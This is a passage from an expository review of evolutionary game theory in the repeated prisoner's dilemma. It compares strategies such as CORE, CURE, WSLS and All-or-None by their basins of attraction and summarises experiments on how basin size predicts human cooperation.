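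WSLS does badly against CORE for the same reason that it does badly against ALLD. After a round of mutual defection, WSLS cooperates, but CORE usually defects because its counter is still below its threshold. Both then defect in the next round, and the cycle repeats. At b = 1.5, CORE averages b/2 = 0.75 per round in this cycle, more than the 0.5 from mutual cooperation, so it dominates WSLS for any θ* of 2 or more. This is an easy test for CORE, because WSLS is not stable even against ALLD at this benefit.

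An extortioner ensures that it earns more than its partner unless both earn zero, so two extortioners earn nothing from each other. CORE earns at least zero against an extortioner. Because CORE is an equilibrium, an extortioner playing against it cannot earn more than b − c, which is what CORE earns against itself. CORE therefore does at least as well as an extortioner against either partner.

When CORE plays AoN₅, the player that starts cooperating first is exploited. CORE's basin is 14% at a threshold of θ* = 3 and 22% at θ* = 4. Zhang and colleagues report that CORE exploits AoN₅ once its threshold is above 5. With rare errors, the change is more gradual. At thresholds of 6 to 8, each player exploits the other once per cycle and the basins are about equal. At θ* = 10, CORE exploits AoN₅ twice for each time AoN₅ exploits it, and CORE's basin reaches 59%.

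In the six tests, CORE clearly beats WSLS and extortionate ZD, whatever the basin sizes. It has a comfortable majority of the basin against TFT and nearly ties with CURE. The other two results depend on the choice of θ*. Since θ* is a free parameter of CORE, a designer can enlarge the basin against ALLD at will in an infinite game, but this slows recovery from errors. When Zhang and colleagues let CORE strategies with thresholds from 1 to 50 compete with one another, a moderate threshold was the most common.

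### Adding a third strategy

Zhang and colleagues then set b to 2 and plotted three triangles. The main text and captions letter the panels differently, but their descriptions can be matched by content. In the triangle with CORE, CURE and ALLC, CORE takes over. The other two triangles include ALLD and a generous ZD strategy, which lets its partner earn more than it does. In one, ALLD and CORE are both stable, and in the other, all three strategies are stable. The captions list the stable corners but not the basin sizes.

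CURE loses its slight advantage over CORE because of ALLC. In a population of CURE players, ALLC does marginally better than CURE because it never answers an error with a defection. ALLC can therefore spread, which lets CORE invade indirectly by exploiting ALLC without limit. CORE's counter starts at zero, so CORE defects while ALLC cooperates, and this mismatch keeps the counter at zero. CORE resists the same kind of invasion because ALLC does very badly in a CORE population.

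The two steps happen at very different speeds, which matters for reading the plot. With b = 2, ε = 0.1% and Δ = 3, a rare ALLC type among CURE players earns only 0.00014 more per round than they do, so its share takes about 4,900 units of time to double. A rare CORE type with θ* = 5 earns 0.14 against CURE, whose players earn almost 1 from each other. CORE's share therefore halves in less than one unit, or about 6,000 times in the period ALLC needs to double.

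Under the replicator equation, CORE can recover from any positive share. In a real population, it would die out long before it could recover, and a new CORE mutant would have to appear after ALLC had become common, which for θ* = 5 means a share above 46%. The finding that CORE takes over is thus evidence that CURE can be undermined, but not that CORE would defeat an established CURE population in any reasonable time.

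### Competing against thousands of strategies

For larger sets of strategies, Zhang and colleagues switched to a finite population with rare mutation. Starting from a population of ALLD, they drew mutants at random from the list, let each take over with its fixation probability at a selection strength of 10, and recorded how often each strategy was the resident. These long-run frequencies are not calculated from basin sizes.

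Neither the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies nor the 65,536 memory-two strategies sustained much cooperation on their own. Adding a single CORE strategy with a threshold of 8 or more raised cooperation sharply in both sets, and CORE became the most common strategy. In the memory-two set, only about one mutation in 65,000 produces CORE, so to be this common it must stay in place for a very long time once it has taken over. This is strong evidence that few of these strategies can displace it. When CURE was also included, CORE remained more common than CURE.

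The benefit used in these runs is uncertain, because the main text gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.2 but the caption gives b = 2. The lower value fits the paper's explanation that no memory-one or memory-two strategy can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium. That would be false at b = 2, since AoN₂ is an equilibrium when b/c is at least 1.5.

If the ratio was 1.2, the result also shows that a strategy can succeed in the long run despite having a smaller basin than ALLD in the pairwise test. At that ratio, CORE with θ* = 8 has a basin of only about 37% against ALLD, which gives ALLD the relative advantage. CORE still became common in the large set, where it can also replace strategies other than ALLD and ALLD has many other rivals.

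The poor performance of memory-two strategies without CORE depends on mutation being rare. In the larger, frequently mutating populations that Nowak simulated, the same 65,536 strategies reached the maximum payoff in every game tested. A further test allowed intermediate probabilities and set the cost at about 95% of the benefit. The median payoff was 54% of the maximum with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. Cooperation at a low benefit therefore does not require a strategy like CORE if the population is large and varied enough. Nowak did not include CORE, so these simulations do not show how it would perform under such conditions.

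Zhang and colleagues also ran CORE against 241 strategies from the Axelrod library, a public software collection of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some of these strategies came from machine learning. The error rate was 1%, and the thresholds were 5 and 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude from ten simulations per setting that CORE consistently outperforms the library when b is at least 1.4. The library contains strategies that people have submitted or trained, so its mix of behaviors is not a representative sample of possible rivals.

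### CURE in its own tests

Li and colleagues tested CURE with Δ = 1 in nine pairwise contests, using Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which do not form a donation game. They started CURE at 0.1% of the population, which is a harder test than having the larger basin. CURE took over from six residents:

- ALLD and an extortionate strategy;
- TFT, a generous TFT and contrite TFT, another error-tolerant variant;
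- HardMajority, one of two strategies in the test that respond to the majority of a partner's past actions.

It failed against ALLC and SoftMajority, the more cooperative of the two majority strategies, since both do slightly better than CURE when errors occur.

WSLS was the only opponent against which the outcome depended on CURE's starting share. At error rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, CURE needed starting shares of 48.8%, 43.7% and 36.8%. The first figure follows from the average payoffs. When CURE meets WSLS, all four outcomes are equally frequent, so each earns (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Two CURE players earn 2.987 each and two WSLS players 2.951, so the threshold is 0.701/(0.701 + 0.737), or 48.8%. Li and colleagues correctly call CURE risk-dominant against WSLS, but at this error rate that result depends on CURE pairs earning about 1% more than WSLS pairs.

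CURE's victory over ALLD from a tiny share depends on the infinite game. CURE cooperates with a defector for the first Δ + 1 rounds and then stops, and a few lost donations have no effect on an infinite average. CORE, in contrast, goes on testing a defector forever. In a game that ends, the initial losses count, and CURE's threshold share becomes that of TFT with δ^(Δ+1) in place of δ. For b = 2 and c = 1, with vanishing errors in the infinite game and none in the shorter one, the shares needed against ALLD are:

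| Strategy | Infinitely many rounds | Ten rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | close to 0% | 11% |
| CURE, Δ = 1 | close to 0% | 23% |
| CURE, Δ = 3 | close to 0% | 52% |
| CORE, θ* = 5 | 20% | 27% |
| CORE, θ* = 10 | 10% | 17% |

A CURE player with a tolerance of 3 thus goes from beating ALLD at almost any starting share to having the smaller basin.

CURE is weak against ALLC, but Li and colleagues found that the two can coexist in a stable mixture if ALLD is also present.

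They also put CURE into a population with 14,641 memory-one strategies, all equally common at the start. CURE took over most of the population, with or without mutation. When they varied the reward for mutual cooperation, CURE was the most common strategy up to a reward of 3.625, generous TFT-like strategies in a narrow band above that, and WSLS from 3.675. Like CORE, CURE therefore does best when the reward for mutual cooperation is lowest. These runs used a discrete-generation version of the replicator equation and all began from the same even mix, so they don't measure the size of CURE's basin of attraction.

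### A tolerant version of All-or-None

A year before CORE, Zhang, Wu and Wang proposed a related strategy, ADCO, in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024). ADCO follows the AoN rule until the two players' actions have matched for K rounds and then for t more. From then on it forgives a single mismatch, but requires another t matching rounds before it forgives again.

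With Axelrod's payoffs, ADCO and ALLD are bistable. ADCO's basin grows with K, and AoN's is only slightly smaller. The paper also reports a series of pairwise simulations in which ADCO takes over from ALLD, and states that these have no threshold. This conflicts with the bistability result. With rare errors, ADCO's threshold against ALLD is 1/(2K − 1), which is 20% for K = 3, so ADCO can win only from a higher starting share. In the same series, ADCO beat CURE at K = 3 but lost to it at K = 30.

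As with CORE, the longest memory was not the best. Among AoN strategies with k from 1 to 50 in a population of 100, AoN₁₆ was the most common. In finite populations, ADCO reached a frequency above 99% against 1,296 memory-one strategies. But Zhang, Wu and Wang point out that a player with enough memory could exploit ADCO by defecting only when ADCO is ready to forgive, and that no strategy in their tests could do this.

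### CURE and human players

CURE is the only one of these new strategies that its designers compared with human behavior. Li and colleagues recruited 172 people online to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for at least 20 rounds. In half of the pairs, the computer reversed each decision with 10% probability. Players learned when this happened to their own decision but not to their partner's. They cooperated in 73.3% of rounds without errors and in 62.7% with errors.

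For each participant, the researchers counted how many of the first 20 decisions each of eight strategies predicted. The strategies included CURE with Δ = 3, TFT, Grim, WSLS and AoN₂. Without errors, all eight did equally well, because most prescribe the same actions as long as both players cooperate. With errors, only CURE predicted all 20 decisions for a substantial number of people.

This evidence is independent of basins and of any model of evolution, but two features of the design favored CURE. In every round, participants saw how often each player had cooperated so far, which is the information a CURE player needs. The comparison also left out ALLC. With a tolerance of 3, CURE seldom stops cooperating with a mostly cooperative partner within 20 rounds, so it is hard to tell people who keep a running balance from people who always cooperate.

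## Which strategies keep a large basin against every rival?

With b = 1.5 and θ* = 5, CORE has a basin of 100% against WSLS, 60% against ALLD and slightly less than 50% against CURE. We can't infer its basin against other rivals from these numbers, and the repeated game allows infinitely many. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (first written in 2012 and revised until 2020), Pedro Dal Bó and Enrique Pujals look for strategies that are guaranteed a large basin against every rival.

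A strategy has a uniformly large basin of attraction if it repels every invasion up to some fixed share K of the population. The invaders may use any finite set of other strategies, in any proportions. The same K must work for all games that are long enough and have rare enough errors. An invasion counts as repelled only if the invaders' total share falls from the start and keeps falling to zero.

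The word "large" is a little misleading, because K only has to be greater than zero. A strategy that always repels an invasion of 3% meets the definition, but a strategy with a basin of 90% against most rivals fails if its basin against some others shrinks towards zero.

### The ratio of miscoordination costs

Against a single rival, a strategy's basin depends on the two payoff differences h. Dal Bó and Pujals call them the costs of miscoordination, because each is what a player loses by using the wrong strategy for the partner at hand. Let L be the rival's difference divided by the strategy's own. The strategy's basin is then

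1 / (1 + L),

which is 50% for L = 1, 20% for L = 4 and 1% for L = 99. A uniformly large basin therefore requires one upper limit on L that holds for all rivals. To show that a strategy lacks such a basin, it is enough to find rivals for which L grows without limit.

The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1991 that ALLD fails this test against Grim in games without errors. L is (δb − c)/((1 − δ)c), the same as against TFT. With b = 2 and c = 1, L is 8 at δ = 0.9, 98 at δ = 0.99 and 998 at δ = 0.999. A Grim player loses one donation to a defector but gains in every round with another Grim player, so the possible loss matters less as games become longer. Dal Bó and Pujals show that ALLD still fails when errors are sufficiently rare.

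### Strategies that never forgive

The same argument rules out every unforgiving strategy, meaning one that defects forever after at least one possible history. Examples are ALLD, which always defects, and Grim, which defects forever after any defection.

To defeat an unforgiving strategy s, Dal Bó and Pujals construct a mutant that copies s until it reaches a history after which two s players would defect until the game ends. The mutant then plays Grim as if the game had just started, cooperating until either player defects. Two mutants can therefore cooperate from that point on.

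Even a very rare fatal history makes s vulnerable. Until that history occurs, s and the mutant act identically, so it is equally likely in every pairing. Its probability therefore multiplies both payoff differences and cancels out of their ratio. From the fatal history on, s plays exactly like ALLD and the mutant exactly like Grim, so L is the same as for those two strategies and grows without limit.

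The 2012 version calculates the basin of Grim itself against a mutant that plays Grim but forgives mutual defection in the first round. Two Grim players both defect in that round only if both make a mistake, which happens in one game in 100 million when ε is 0.0001. Grim's basin against the mutant is nevertheless about 11% at δ = 0.9 and 1% at δ = 0.99, for b = 2 and c = 1.

The rarity of the history does slow the mutant's growth. At δ = 0.9, the forgiving mutant needs more than 400 million units of time to grow from 50% to 90% against Grim, compared with about 4 for TFT against ALLD, because the mutant and Grim earn different amounts only in the one game in 100 million where that history occurs. The theorem correctly describes where the replicator equation leads, but selection this weak would have almost no effect in a real population. Grim has more serious problems when errors are common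 enough to end cooperation in many games.

### Why symmetric strategies must be efficient

A strategy needs more than forgiveness to keep a large basin against every rival. A strategy is symmetric if its next action depends on what happened but not on which player did it. ALLC, ALLD, Grim and WSLS are symmetric, while TFT is not, because it responds to the partner's defections but not to its own. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that a symmetric strategy with a uniformly large basin must be asymptotically efficient, which means that after every history, including those that arise only through errors, two players using it return to earning b − c per round in the long run.

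To illustrate the proof with numbers, let b = 2 and c = 1, so full cooperation gives each player 1 per round. Suppose that after some history, two players using a symmetric strategy s get only 0.8 in the long run. Suppose also that s has a basin of at least 20% against every rival, so L never exceeds 4.

Consider a mutant that copies s except that, after this history, it cooperates when s would defect. If the partner cooperates too, the mutant cooperates forever. If the partner defects, the mutant goes back to copying s. Two mutants then earn 1. In a mixed pair, both players follow s after the failed offer, and because s is symmetric, they choose the same action in every later round. In the long run both earn the same amount, v. The ratio of miscoordination costs is therefore

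L = (1 − v) / (0.8 − v).

For L to be at most 4, v must be 0.733 or less, so s has to punish the offer of cooperation. But two s players can also arrive at this punishment by mistake, and they then earn at most 0.733. A new mutant can offer cooperation at that point, so s must punish the new offer more harshly, with a payoff of at most 0.644. The next limits are 0.526, 0.368, 0.157 and −0.124. Two players who always choose the same action cannot earn less than zero, so no strategy can keep L to 4 or less.

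A smaller guaranteed basin would only make this sequence longer. For any fixed K, the gap between v and full cooperation must grow by at least a fixed factor at each step until the required payoff becomes impossible.

For asymmetric strategies, the proof breaks down because the two players in a mixed pair may earn different amounts. Dal Bó and Pujals obtain a weaker result that depends on a, the largest long-run share of rounds in which one player exploits the other when both use the strategy. From the start of the game, two players must earn at least

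(b − c) − a(b + c).

For b = 2 and c = 1 this is 1 − 3a, which guarantees nothing once a reaches one third. After an error, two TFT players take turns exploiting each other every round, so a is 1 and the result does not restrict TFT. TFT fails instead because, with errors, it cannot repel even a tiny invasion by ALLC. Dal Bó and Pujals leave open whether any inefficient asymmetric strategy has a uniformly large basin.

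### Invaders that help each other

So far, each mutant has invaded alone. In the made-up game described earlier, two invaders succeeded together where each would have failed alone. The 2012 version shows how to build such a trio from strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The following payoffs, for b = 2, c = 1 and very long games, have the required structure:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C |
|---|---|---|---|
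| **A** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **B** | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1 |
| **C** | 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 |

A players always cooperate with each other. B and C both open with a defection, which starts a long sequence of moves against A that halves A's payoff but lowers the invader's by only 0.01. If the partner has also opened with a defection, B cooperates in the second round and C defects. When B meets C, their second moves therefore differ, which lets each identify the other type, and they cooperate from then on. Two B players or two C players make the same second move and then cooperate only about half of the time.

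A earns more than B against both A and B, so it takes over from any starting mix of the two. The same is true of A and C. But if B and C invade together in equal numbers, A declines once each makes up more than 2% of the population. The population then settles at half B and half C, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.75. A takes over from less than 1% of all possible starting mixes of the three strategies.

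To rule this out, one might have to check every possible group of invaders. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that checking pairs is enough. Let xᵢ be the share of invader i and X the total share of all invaders. Let Nᵢ be the amount by which a resident out-earns invader i when the partner is a resident, and Eᵢⱼ the amount by which invader i out-earns a resident when the partner is invader j. The residents' lead over the population average is then

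(1 − X) × (sum of all xᵢNᵢ) − (sum of all xᵢxⱼEᵢⱼ).

The effect of invaders helping each other depends only on products of two population shares, however many strategies take part, so three invaders cannot produce an effect that none of their pairs produces.

Dal Bó and Pujals call the resulting requirement the trifecta condition because it involves the resident and two invaders. It requires a single number M such that, for every pair of invaders i and j, Eᵢⱼ + Eⱼᵢ is at most M times the larger of Nᵢ and Nⱼ. The resident then repels every invasion with a total share below 1/(M + 2). In the example, B and C each earn 0.5 more than A against the other invader, but only 0.01 less than A against A. M is therefore 100, and the theorem guarantees a basin of only about 1%.

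The condition is sufficient, but it can underestimate how large an invasion a strategy repels. A repels an evenly divided invasion of up to 3.9%, which is more than the condition guarantees. In the 2012 version, Dal Bó and Pujals leave open whether every strategy with a uniformly large basin must meet a condition of this kind.

### Why WSLS qualifies

Because there are infinitely many pairs of invaders to check, Dal Bó and Pujals derive a cross-ratio condition that involves one rival at a time. It compares how far two payoffs fall below what residents earn from each other: a resident's payoff against the rival, and the rival's payoff against a resident. The first shortfall must be at most a fixed multiple of the second. A rival that does almost as well against residents as they do against each other can therefore lower a resident's payoff only slightly.

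Strategy A in the example violates this condition. A loses 0.5 when it meets B, and B falls short by only 0.01, so the ratio is 50. In other trios of this kind, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

The cross-ratio condition guarantees a uniformly large basin if the strategy meets two further requirements. First, after every history, two residents must lose only a limited number of rounds' worth of payoff before they cooperate again. Second, every departure from the strategy, after any history, must lower the player's payoff by at least a fixed fraction of one round's payoff. Invaders who cooperate with each other then have little to gain, because residents already earn nearly as much and each departure lowers the invader's payoff.

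WSLS meets all of these conditions if 2R > T + P, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and P the payoff for mutual defection. In the donation game, this becomes 2(b − c) > b, or b > 2c. Under the same condition, one round of punishment is enough to make WSLS an equilibrium.

If b is lower, a strategy can still keep a large basin by punishing for longer. Dal Bó and Pujals define a trigger strategy, Tⁿ, that responds to any departure from its rule with n rounds of defection. It is almost the same as All-or-None, except that two players who cooperate when they should be defecting must restart the punishment. The proof requires n to be greater than c/(b − c), so three rounds are enough at b = 1.5 and six at b = 1.2. For any prisoner's dilemma, some Tⁿ has a uniformly large basin.

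Their paper predates CORE and CURE, but the same reasoning covers both. CORE answers exploitation with at least θ* rounds of defection and returns to cooperation within θ* rounds after any error, so it qualifies if θ* is greater than c/(b − c). CURE with a tolerance of at least 1 does not qualify. A mutant that defects in the first round and then follows CURE gains c against a CURE player, who tolerates the single defection. Against another mutant, it also does better than a CURE player would, because it doesn't donate in the first round. In any game that can end, the mutant therefore takes over from any starting mix of the two.

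### How large is uniformly large?

The theorems establish that these basins do not vanish, but they do not give their size. A particularly dangerous rival puts an upper limit on it. In the first round, this rival does the opposite of what the resident strategy would do. It then cooperates forever if its partner made the same move, and defects forever otherwise. Dal Bó and Pujals call signals of this kind a "secret handshake", a term the economist Arthur Robson introduced in 1990.

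Against WSLS or CORE, this handshake defector earns the same as ALLD in a very long game. But handshake defectors earn b − c from each other, where ALLD players earn nothing. With c = 1 and very rare errors, the basins are:

| Resident strategy | Benefit b | Basin against ALLD | Basin against the handshake defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 2.1 | 9% | 3% |
| WSLS | 3 | 50% | 17% |
| WSLS | 10 | 89% | 30% |
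| CORE, θ* = 5 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| CORE, θ* = 10 | 1.5 | 80% | 38% |

WSLS's basin against the handshake defector is always a third of its basin against ALLD, so it stays below 33% however large the benefit is. Testing only against ALLD therefore makes WSLS and CORE seem much more robust than they are.

No strategy can escape this rival completely. Suppose that two residents earn v per round. The handshake defector earns at least 0 against a resident, apart from the opening round, and the resident earns at most 0 against it. The resident's basin is therefore at most

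v / (v + b − c).

Since v cannot exceed b − c, the limit is one half. In very long games, no strategy has a basin of more than 50% against every possible rival, so none has a relative advantage over all others. The 50% criterion is therefore suited to ranking a pair of strategies but not to identifying an overall winner.

The formula also shows that strategies with low payoffs have smaller guaranteed basins. The 2012 version shows a related result, that a strategy that always repels invasions of size K must earn more than K(b − c) per round against itself after any history.

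### How rare errors have to be

These results assume that players are patient and errors are rare. The second assumption is strong, because errors must become rare faster than games become long. In the 2013 version, Dal Bó and Pujals say they need this restriction for technical reasons, since it lets them approximate payoffs by what players would get if no further error occurred.

The 2020 proof covers WSLS with b = 3 and c = 1 only when the error rate ε is below roughly (1 − δ)²/384. For games that average ten rounds, this limit is 0.0026%, which means at most about one game in 1,900 contains an error. For games that average a hundred rounds, it is at most about one in 19,000. The 1% error rate common in simulations is far above these limits, so the proof does not apply there, though WSLS may still have a uniformly large basin.

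The results are less sensitive to the learning rule. They hold for any dynamics in which strategies that earn more than average become more common and those that earn less become less common.

### Is any strategy robust?

Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin reached a similar conclusion about efficiency in 1990. Maskin's *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (2009) illustrates it with b = 3, c = 1 and a strategy called ALT, which alternates between cooperation and defection until someone breaks the pattern, and then defects forever. Two ALT players earn 1 per round on average, instead of the 2 they would earn by always cooperating. Without errors, no mutant can do better in an ALT population, because any departure from the pattern ends all cooperation. With errors, a mutant can offer cooperation after the pattern has broken, as the forgiving variant of Grim does.

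Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, with patient players and rare errors, evolutionarily stable strategies in the prisoner's dilemma exist and must be almost fully cooperative. WSLS is one of them for these payoffs. But Fudenberg and Maskin consider only one mutant at a time and only strategies of finite complexity. Bernergård, in *Evolution and Cooperation*, connects the limit on complexity with the fact that play between such strategies eventually repeats itself. Dal Bó and Pujals drop both restrictions, but can prove full efficiency only for symmetric strategies, while Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem does not require symmetry.

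The forgiving mutant succeeds because it can make the pair better off. Maskin gives an example of a different game in which a mutant cannot. Two players earn 2 each, although they could earn a total of 5. If one of them deviates, the punishment gives one player 1 and the other 4. These payoffs already add up to 5, so no mutant can make the pair better off, and the inefficient strategy remains stable. In the donation game, one-sided exploitation gives the pair a total of only b − c, half of what mutual cooperation gives, so there is always room to improve the pair's total.

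Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak studied the game without errors in 1997, using a weaker form of stability that tolerates ties. As Dal Bó and Pujals summarize it, the study found that cooperative and retaliatory strategies are the most robust to invasion. Bendor and Swistak measure robustness by a strategy's minimal stabilizing frequency, the smallest population share at which it can withstand every invasion. Efficient strategies have the advantage because they can withstand the handshake defector at a smaller share. In a very long game, a strategy that earns v against itself needs a share of at least (b − c)/(v + b − c) to do so, which is one half for a fully cooperative strategy and the whole population for ALLD.

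García and van Veelen also exclude errors, but reach the opposite conclusion about robustness. Since indirect invasions can undermine every equilibrium when players are patient, they infer that none is fundamentally more stable than any other. They saw cooperation rise and collapse in simulations of 512 or 1,024 players, who could use any strategy that a machine with finitely many states can carry out. They counted a population as being at a strategy while at least 90% of its members used it, which let them ignore short-lived mutants.

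Bendor and Swistak ask how large an invasion a strategy can withstand under selection alone. García and van Veelen also allow chance to replace the residents with a mutant that does equally well. A retaliatory strategy may need only half of the population to be safe, but when players make no errors, selection does not prevent ALLC players from drifting in and pushing its share below half.

Errors can create selection against ALLC in a WSLS population. With b = 3 and c = 1, an ALLC player does as well as the others until someone makes a mistake. WSLS players then exploit it until the next mistake. With infinitely many rounds and a 1% error rate, ALLC earns about 1.4 less per round than WSLS, so it has practically no chance of spreading.

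At the error rates that the 2020 proof requires, however, this protection almost disappears. At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001%, ALLC earns only 0.0005 less per round. In a population of 100 under the imitation process with β = 1, a lone ALLC player has about a 0.98% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. Once ALLC has taken over, ALLD can invade. Even a small complexity cost, of the kind van Veelen and García study, would outweigh the advantage that such rare errors give to strategies that are ready to punish, and would favor strategies that have lost this ability.

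Even a 1% error rate leaves other near-ties. For example, a mutant might play WSLS but cooperate unconditionally after round ten with anyone who defected in all of the first ten rounds. A WSLS partner does this only by making five mistakes, which happens in about one game in 10 billion. Selection against the mutant is therefore negligible, and it can spread by chance in a finite population. Once it is common, a player who deliberately defects in the first ten rounds can exploit it for the rest of the game.

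This does not contradict the theorem of Dal Bó and Pujals. The replicator equation has no random drift, so a rare mutant with even the slightest disadvantage eventually dies out. In a finite population, a uniformly large basin limits the effect of selection on an established strategy, but not the effect of chance.

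## Does basin size predict how often people cooperate?

Experimental economists use basins to predict how people behave when they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. They calculate ALLD's basin against Grim or TFT from the payoffs and the continuation probability, and take a large basin as a sign that cooperation is risky. In experiments, people cooperate more often when ALLD's basin is small, especially once they have some experience. A basin just under 50% is usually not small enough for most people to cooperate.

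### From payoffs to a required belief

In one game in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2025), two players get $20 each if both cooperate and $11 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $29 and the cooperator $2. This is a donation game in which cooperating costs a player $9 and gives the partner $18, and each player also gets $11 every round. The continuation probability is 3/4, so on average three more rounds follow the first.

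Suppose a player is choosing between ALLD and Grim and expects the partner to use one of the two. Cooperating in the first round costs the player $9, whatever the partner does. If the partner plays Grim, the player also earns an extra $9 in each later round, for an average total of $27. If the partner plays ALLD, the player earns nothing extra. If p is the probability that the partner plays Grim, then Grim is the better choice when 27p > 9, or p > 1/3. ALLD is better when p is below 1/3, so its basin is 33%.

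This is also TFT's threshold share against ALLD for b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, because Grim and TFT earn the same in this comparison. Experimenters interpret it as how confident a player must be that the partner will reciprocate for cooperation to be worth trying.

Many experiments use prisoner's dilemmas that are not donation games. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited. Then

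ALLD's basin = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [R − (1 − δ)T − δP + (1 − δ)(P − S)].

The numerator is how much less Grim earns than ALLD against a defector. The terms R − (1 − δ)T − δP add up to how much more Grim earns than ALLD against a Grim player. If that sum is negative, ALLD is the better choice whatever a player believes about the opponent's strategy, and researchers set its basin to 100%.

### The first tests

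Economists used to ask only whether cooperation could be an equilibrium. The answer does not depend on S, because in a cooperative equilibrium nobody expects to be exploited. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives from a set of axioms a stricter condition that does depend on S. For the donation game, this condition is δ > 2c/(b + c), which is also the condition for TFT to have a larger basin than ALLD. The paper reports that the condition had strong predictive power in an experiment.

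In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested whether basin size itself predicts cooperation. They recruited 266 students and set T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 points. R was 32, 40 or 48 points and δ was 1/2 or 3/4, which gives six settings. Each student played 23 to 77 matches in a single setting. A match is one complete repeated game with one partner. First-round choices are the easiest to compare because the partners have not yet reacted to each other.

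| R | δ | ALLD's basin | First-round cooperation, first match | First-round cooperation, all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 100% | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first match, cooperation was only loosely related to basin size. Over all matches, cooperation rose from 10% to 85% as the basin shrank, except that it fell slightly between the basins of 81% and 72%.

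In the three settings where ALLD's basin was below 50%, first-round cooperation rose from 47% in early matches to 71% in matches that began after about 110 rounds of play. But these settings differed widely, and in three of their nine sessions students cooperated less in the last match than in the first. In the two settings where cooperation was an equilibrium but ALLD's basin was above 50%, cooperation fell from 31% to 22%.

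### What happens around 50%

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, later pooled the data from many such experiments. Their survey covers 2,415 subjects in 32 settings from 15 papers. First-round cooperation was as follows:

| Match | ALLD's basin above 50% | ALLD's basin below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 54% |
| Seventh | 16% | 56% |
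| Fifteenth | 20% | 63% |

The middle column includes one-shot games and other settings in which ALLD's basin is 100%. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

Boczoń and colleagues fitted a curve to part of these data, from matches 16 to 20. It predicts first-round cooperation of 84% when ALLD's basin is 4%, 50% when it is 33%, and 24% when it is 69%. A setting where ALLD's basin is 45% would meet the 50% criterion, but the curve predicts that most people would defect in the first round.

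The 50% line seems to matter mainly because cooperation falls more steeply with the size of ALLD's basin below 50% than above it. In the survey's estimates for the fifteenth match, increasing the basin by 10 percentage points lowers cooperation by about 11 points if the basin is below 50%. Above 50%, the estimated drop is about 3 points and is not statistically significant. The difference between the two slopes is also not significant, so the data do not firmly establish that the slope changes at exactly 50%.

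One setting in Blonski and colleagues' experiment shows why the loss from being exploited matters. With δ = 3/4, defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating raised a player's payoff by as much as moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but being exploited reduced it by eight times that amount. Cooperation could be an equilibrium, but ALLD's basin was 80%, and by the seventh match at most 5% of subjects cooperated in the first round. The dollar game above has the same δ and the same relative gain from exploiting a cooperator, but the loss from being exploited is only as large as that gain, and about half of the subjects cooperated.

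### Why experience matters

In the earliest experiments, repetition had little effect on cooperation. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had subjects play one match per setting, with relative payoffs equivalent to those of a donation game where b = 3 and c = 1. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 shrinks ALLD's basin from 100% to 6%, but first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%.

Dal Bó and Fréchette used the newer data to estimate what would have happened with more matches. For the same change in δ, they predict that cooperation would increase from 49% to 62% in the first match and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Basin size is therefore a poor predictor of how beginners play and mostly predicts what people learn to do with experience.

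Subjects whose previous partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of the next match, even though they usually had a different partner. One would expect this if people revise their beliefs about how many others cooperate. Subjects were also 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous match had lasted 15 rounds rather than five, even though they knew the continuation probability. Most understood what it implied. When δ was 3/4, they guessed on average that a match would last 3.8 rounds, close to the correct answer of four.

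### Larger groups and a chance to talk

The pooled experiments varied the basin's size through payoffs and δ. Boczoń and colleagues also varied it through the number of players. In their group game, a cooperator gets $20 only if everyone else cooperates too. With the $9 cost, cooperating is worthwhile only if a player believes there is at least a one-third chance that all the others will reciprocate. If three others decide independently, each must reciprocate with a probability of at least 69%, because 0.69³ is about one third.

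They also lowered the cost of cooperating from $9 to $1 but kept the $9 gain from successful cooperation, so that very different games had the same basin. The table compares their results for the last five of 20 matches with the curve fitted to two-player games:

| Players | Cost | ALLD's basin | First round: predicted | First round: observed | Later rounds: predicted | Later rounds: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
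| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 37% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 50% | 79% | 37% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 24% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 24% | 36% | 16% | 19% |

The curve predicted cooperation in later rounds fairly well, except in groups of four with the high cost, where cooperation almost disappeared. It predicted first-round cooperation in groups less well, because people were much more willing to try cooperating when it cost only $1. Ghidoni and Suetens studied repeated games in which players move in turn and also found that such measures predict later rounds better than first rounds.

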